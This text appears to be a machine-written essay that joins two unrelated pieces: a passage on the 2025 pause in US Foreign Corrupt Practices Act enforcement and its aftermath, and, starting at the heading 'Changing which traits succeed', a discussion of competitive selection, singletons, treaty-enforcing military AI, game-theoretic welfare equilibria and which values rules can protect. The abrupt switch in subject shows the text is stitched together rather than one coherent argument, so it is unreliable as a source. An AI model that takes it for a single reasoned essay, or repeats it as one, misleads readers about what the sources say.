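On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a general pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. In *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*, Trump (2025) declared that officials had stretched the law "beyond proper bounds" and that it now harmed American interests. He told reporters, "It's going to mean a lot more business for America," according to The Washington Times (2025). ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law* reports that he gave the attorney general 180 days to write guidelines that put "American economic competitiveness" among the priorities.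 The guidelines, issued that June, told prosecutors to look for bribery that had cost American companies business.

His argument was stronger in 1977, when American firms' main rivals could bribe legally. It still partly holds, because the United States has enforced its law more vigorously than most members of the convention. But American prosecutors also pursued foreign companies, including Siemens and Airbus, which paid some of the largest penalties. A pause that covers everyone frees those rivals from American enforcement too. It also hurts any American firm that refuses to bribe on principle, because its American competitors are now less likely to be prosecuted for bribery.

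In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) judged that the pause, staff cuts and reversals of sanctions had weakened American enforcement and leadership. McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers (2026) thought in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* that the administration was erasing earlier gains, though they saw sources of resilience at home and abroad.

Prosecutions have not stopped altogether. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials. His employer had settled its case in 2012, so his plea is weak evidence of how prosecutors treat new bribes. In November the Justice Department brought its first action under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law against foreign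 officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases could also draw attention to companies that deal with those officials.

Other countries have continued to enforce foreign-bribery rules without American leadership. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running investigations in October 2026. In *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees a European commitment to the rules even without the United States, but also obstacles to Europe taking over the American role.

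It is too early to tell whether the pause has won American companies any contracts. Many companies have good reason not to change their conduct. Congress hasn't repealed the law, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a new administration in 2029 could prosecute a bribe paid in 2026. A company with business in London or Paris also has to worry about British or French prosecutors.

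### Changing which traits succeed

Taxes and bans could also protect leisure, play and other process values against the non-stop drudgery that Bostrom feared. He considered stopping agents who care only about growth from appearing, but rejected this as the main defence because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply faster. Others could develop such preferences as they learned and changed, unless society banned all experimentation.

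Bostrom therefore proposed changing which traits succeed. Banning efficient but joyless ways of working would greatly reduce output, so he preferred to tax them and subsidize agents who live in ways worth preserving. Suppose a country has equal numbers of people who never rest and produce 100 a year, and people who take time to dance and produce 90. A tax of 5 on each of the first group pays for a subsidy of 5 to each of the second, and everyone ends up with 95. The dancers are no longer at a competitive disadvantage, and the country still benefits from the others' higher output.

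Bostrom doubted that dancing would survive without help from taxes, even if the people who value it paid for it themselves. More productive agents might rob the dancers or persuade the government to favour their own interests, and the dancers' descendants might not care about dancing. Even if millions of people wanted dancing to survive, each could reasonably think that her own contribution would make no difference.

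The tax creates a new difficulty if a neighbouring country has no such tax. If everyone there works without rest, average output is 100 instead of 95. If both countries reinvest everything, the country with the dancers will have half as much capital as its neighbour by the time the neighbour has grown a millionfold. Bostrom argued that selection would then return between countries instead of within them. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a single highest-level authority with no outside competitors and no internal challengers able to overthrow it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforced itself.

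### Three ways to stop competitive pressure

The country with the dancers could survive without a world authority if its neighbour agreed to the same tax or couldn't conquer it. These are two of the three conditions that Assadi says could stop competition from deciding the future.

The first condition is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give an advantage but make the world worse. States might create one by gradually giving up power, or a single state might conquer the rest. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi adds that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

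Strong multilateral coordination would let many independent powers enforce limits on one another. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved one spot over each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They could enforce this themselves, because a fisher who found someone else in his spot knew at once who had broken the rule.

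States have a harder time keeping agreements, partly because an agreement can change which state is stronger. In one of Assadi's examples, two countries both believe that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but it could then use those resources to demand more. To prevent this, countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

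Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) develops the second idea. Two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm this. The inspection would have to be extremely good. In a 2015 programming contest that Assadi describes, entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

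The third condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would allow a community to ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farming peoples couldn't reach them by sea. Distances in space might one day offer similar protection. But a community that relies on distance has to survive until its rivals are far enough away, and distance doesn't help if surviving until then means postponing values that can't wait.

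### The dangers of control

An authority strong enough to suppress ruthless competitors could also become a tyranny. Carlsmith compared the attempt to keep future rivals from growing strong to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for more control may get a totalitarian or incompetent authority, though they usually imagine one that controls things as they would like. Carlsmith also feared stagnation, with the same culture everywhere and nobody free to try a better one. He still thought the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from power-maximizing agents.

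Bostrom answered the charge of uniformity by arguing that a singleton could interfere very little in people's lives and allow experiments, because it could step in if one turned out badly. This answers only part of the objection. Even a minimal authority has to notice every serious challenger and be able to defeat it. Today a government that rules badly may lose skilled workers to another country or fall behind a better-run rival, but a singleton would face neither pressure.

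A majority might be able to restrain unscrupulous agents without creating a permanent ruler. Christiano made this exception when he granted that scruples could undermine the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose unscrupulous agents start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow at 5 per cent a year, while scruples reduce everyone else's growth rate by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent. The unscrupulous agents would need about 480 years to reach a tenth of the total. The majority would therefore have plenty of time to act, provided it can identify these agents and they can't win a decisive contest while they are small.

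The majority may find it harder to agree than to win. Each member would rather leave enforcement to the others, and some would rather copy the unscrupulous than fight them. A majority will also enforce only the scruples that most of its members share. It may even punish a minority for having stricter ones, as Alberta did when it banned land sales to the pacifist Hutterites.

A bargain with power-maximizing agents can also break down as their power grows. These agents don't mind ruthless competition, but they might accept a deal to avoid losing resources in a war. Suppose one of them accepts 45 per cent of all resources in return for peace, and its resources then grow at 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grow at 4.5 per cent. After about 40 years it will hold half of the total and can demand better terms. The deal lasts only if it also limits that agent's growth and somebody can enforce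 the limit after the balance of power has changed.

Even a singleton that covered all of humanity might meet a rival from outside. A member of Carlsmith's audience asked what would happen if a civilization that had restrained its own competition encountered aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilization would probably lose or get caught in an arms race, but he guessed that life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet.

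### Whether two states can treat their citizens well

At a July 2025 workshop on the world after human-level AI, two speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects their people. One of them, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe. According to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), MacInnes reasoned that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A new technology that seems harmless in itself can therefore make people's lives worse if it gives an advantage to institutions that restrict their welfare. Schaeffer wasn't sure whether the argument was obvious or wrong. The steps seem sound, but they show only that such harm is possible. How often it happens depends on how often treating people badly makes a state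 stronger.

Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied in the next talk. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that he used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones become more common. He argued that competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

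A repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests one reason the number of states might matter. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 2 a year if both look after their citizens and 1 if neither does. A state that cuts welfare to build up its army gets 3 in the first year, but its rival then makes the same cuts permanently. The first state gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later year, so it does better not to cut welfare if its government values next year more than half as much as this one. With twenty states, a government that punishes one offender by cutting its own people's welfare to build up its army also threatens the other eighteen.

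This reassurance is fairly weak. If a single year's advantage is enough to win a war, the rival never gets to respond. Mutual neglect is also an equilibrium, since neither state gains by being the only one to restore welfare. And a third state, with no part in their arrangement, may gain ground on both.

### Which values a common rule can protect

A common rule works best for values whose violation outsiders can see. For example, the laws of war have been better at limiting the use of poison gas than at protecting civilians.

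| Value | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| A shared day of rest | Whether shops and factories are open |
| Not employing children | Who is working in the factory |
| Not bribing officials | Payments, contracts and complaints from losing bidders |
| Not lying | Whether a specific claim matches the facts |
| Not exploiting people | Prices and terms, but not how desperate the other side was |
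| Working with love or care | Very little |

A day of rest is probably the easiest of these to protect, because anyone walking past can see whether a shop is open. If two rival towns both close their markets on Fridays, neither loses trade to the other. Limits on working hours are a little harder to enforce, since an inspector can count hours in the office but not the messages a lawyer answers at home. Child labour is easy to find in a local factory but much harder at a foreign supplier's supplier.

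Bribery is hard to detect because both the payer and the official want to hide it. But it leaves some evidence, and other people have a reason to report it. D'Souza notes that many investigations begin with allegations from competitors or with accountants in tax offices. A lie told in private may leave no evidence. The law can more easily punish a merchant who sells brass as gold than one who falsely tells a customer that another buyer is about to take the last ring.

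Exploitation is even harder to regulate, because an inspector who knows every fact may still not know whether a bargain was unfair. Lawmakers can set a minimum wage or cap the price of water after a flood, and enforce it. Such a rule will miss some exploitation and forbid some bargains that both sides would have been happy with. An owner whose scruples are stricter than the law still bears the extra cost herself.

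Rules can do least for values that consist in a person's motives or experience. A law could require bakers to knead by hand, and an inspector could check that they did. A baker who loves kneading would then no longer lose business to rivals with machines, but she would have no advantage over a faster baker who hated it.
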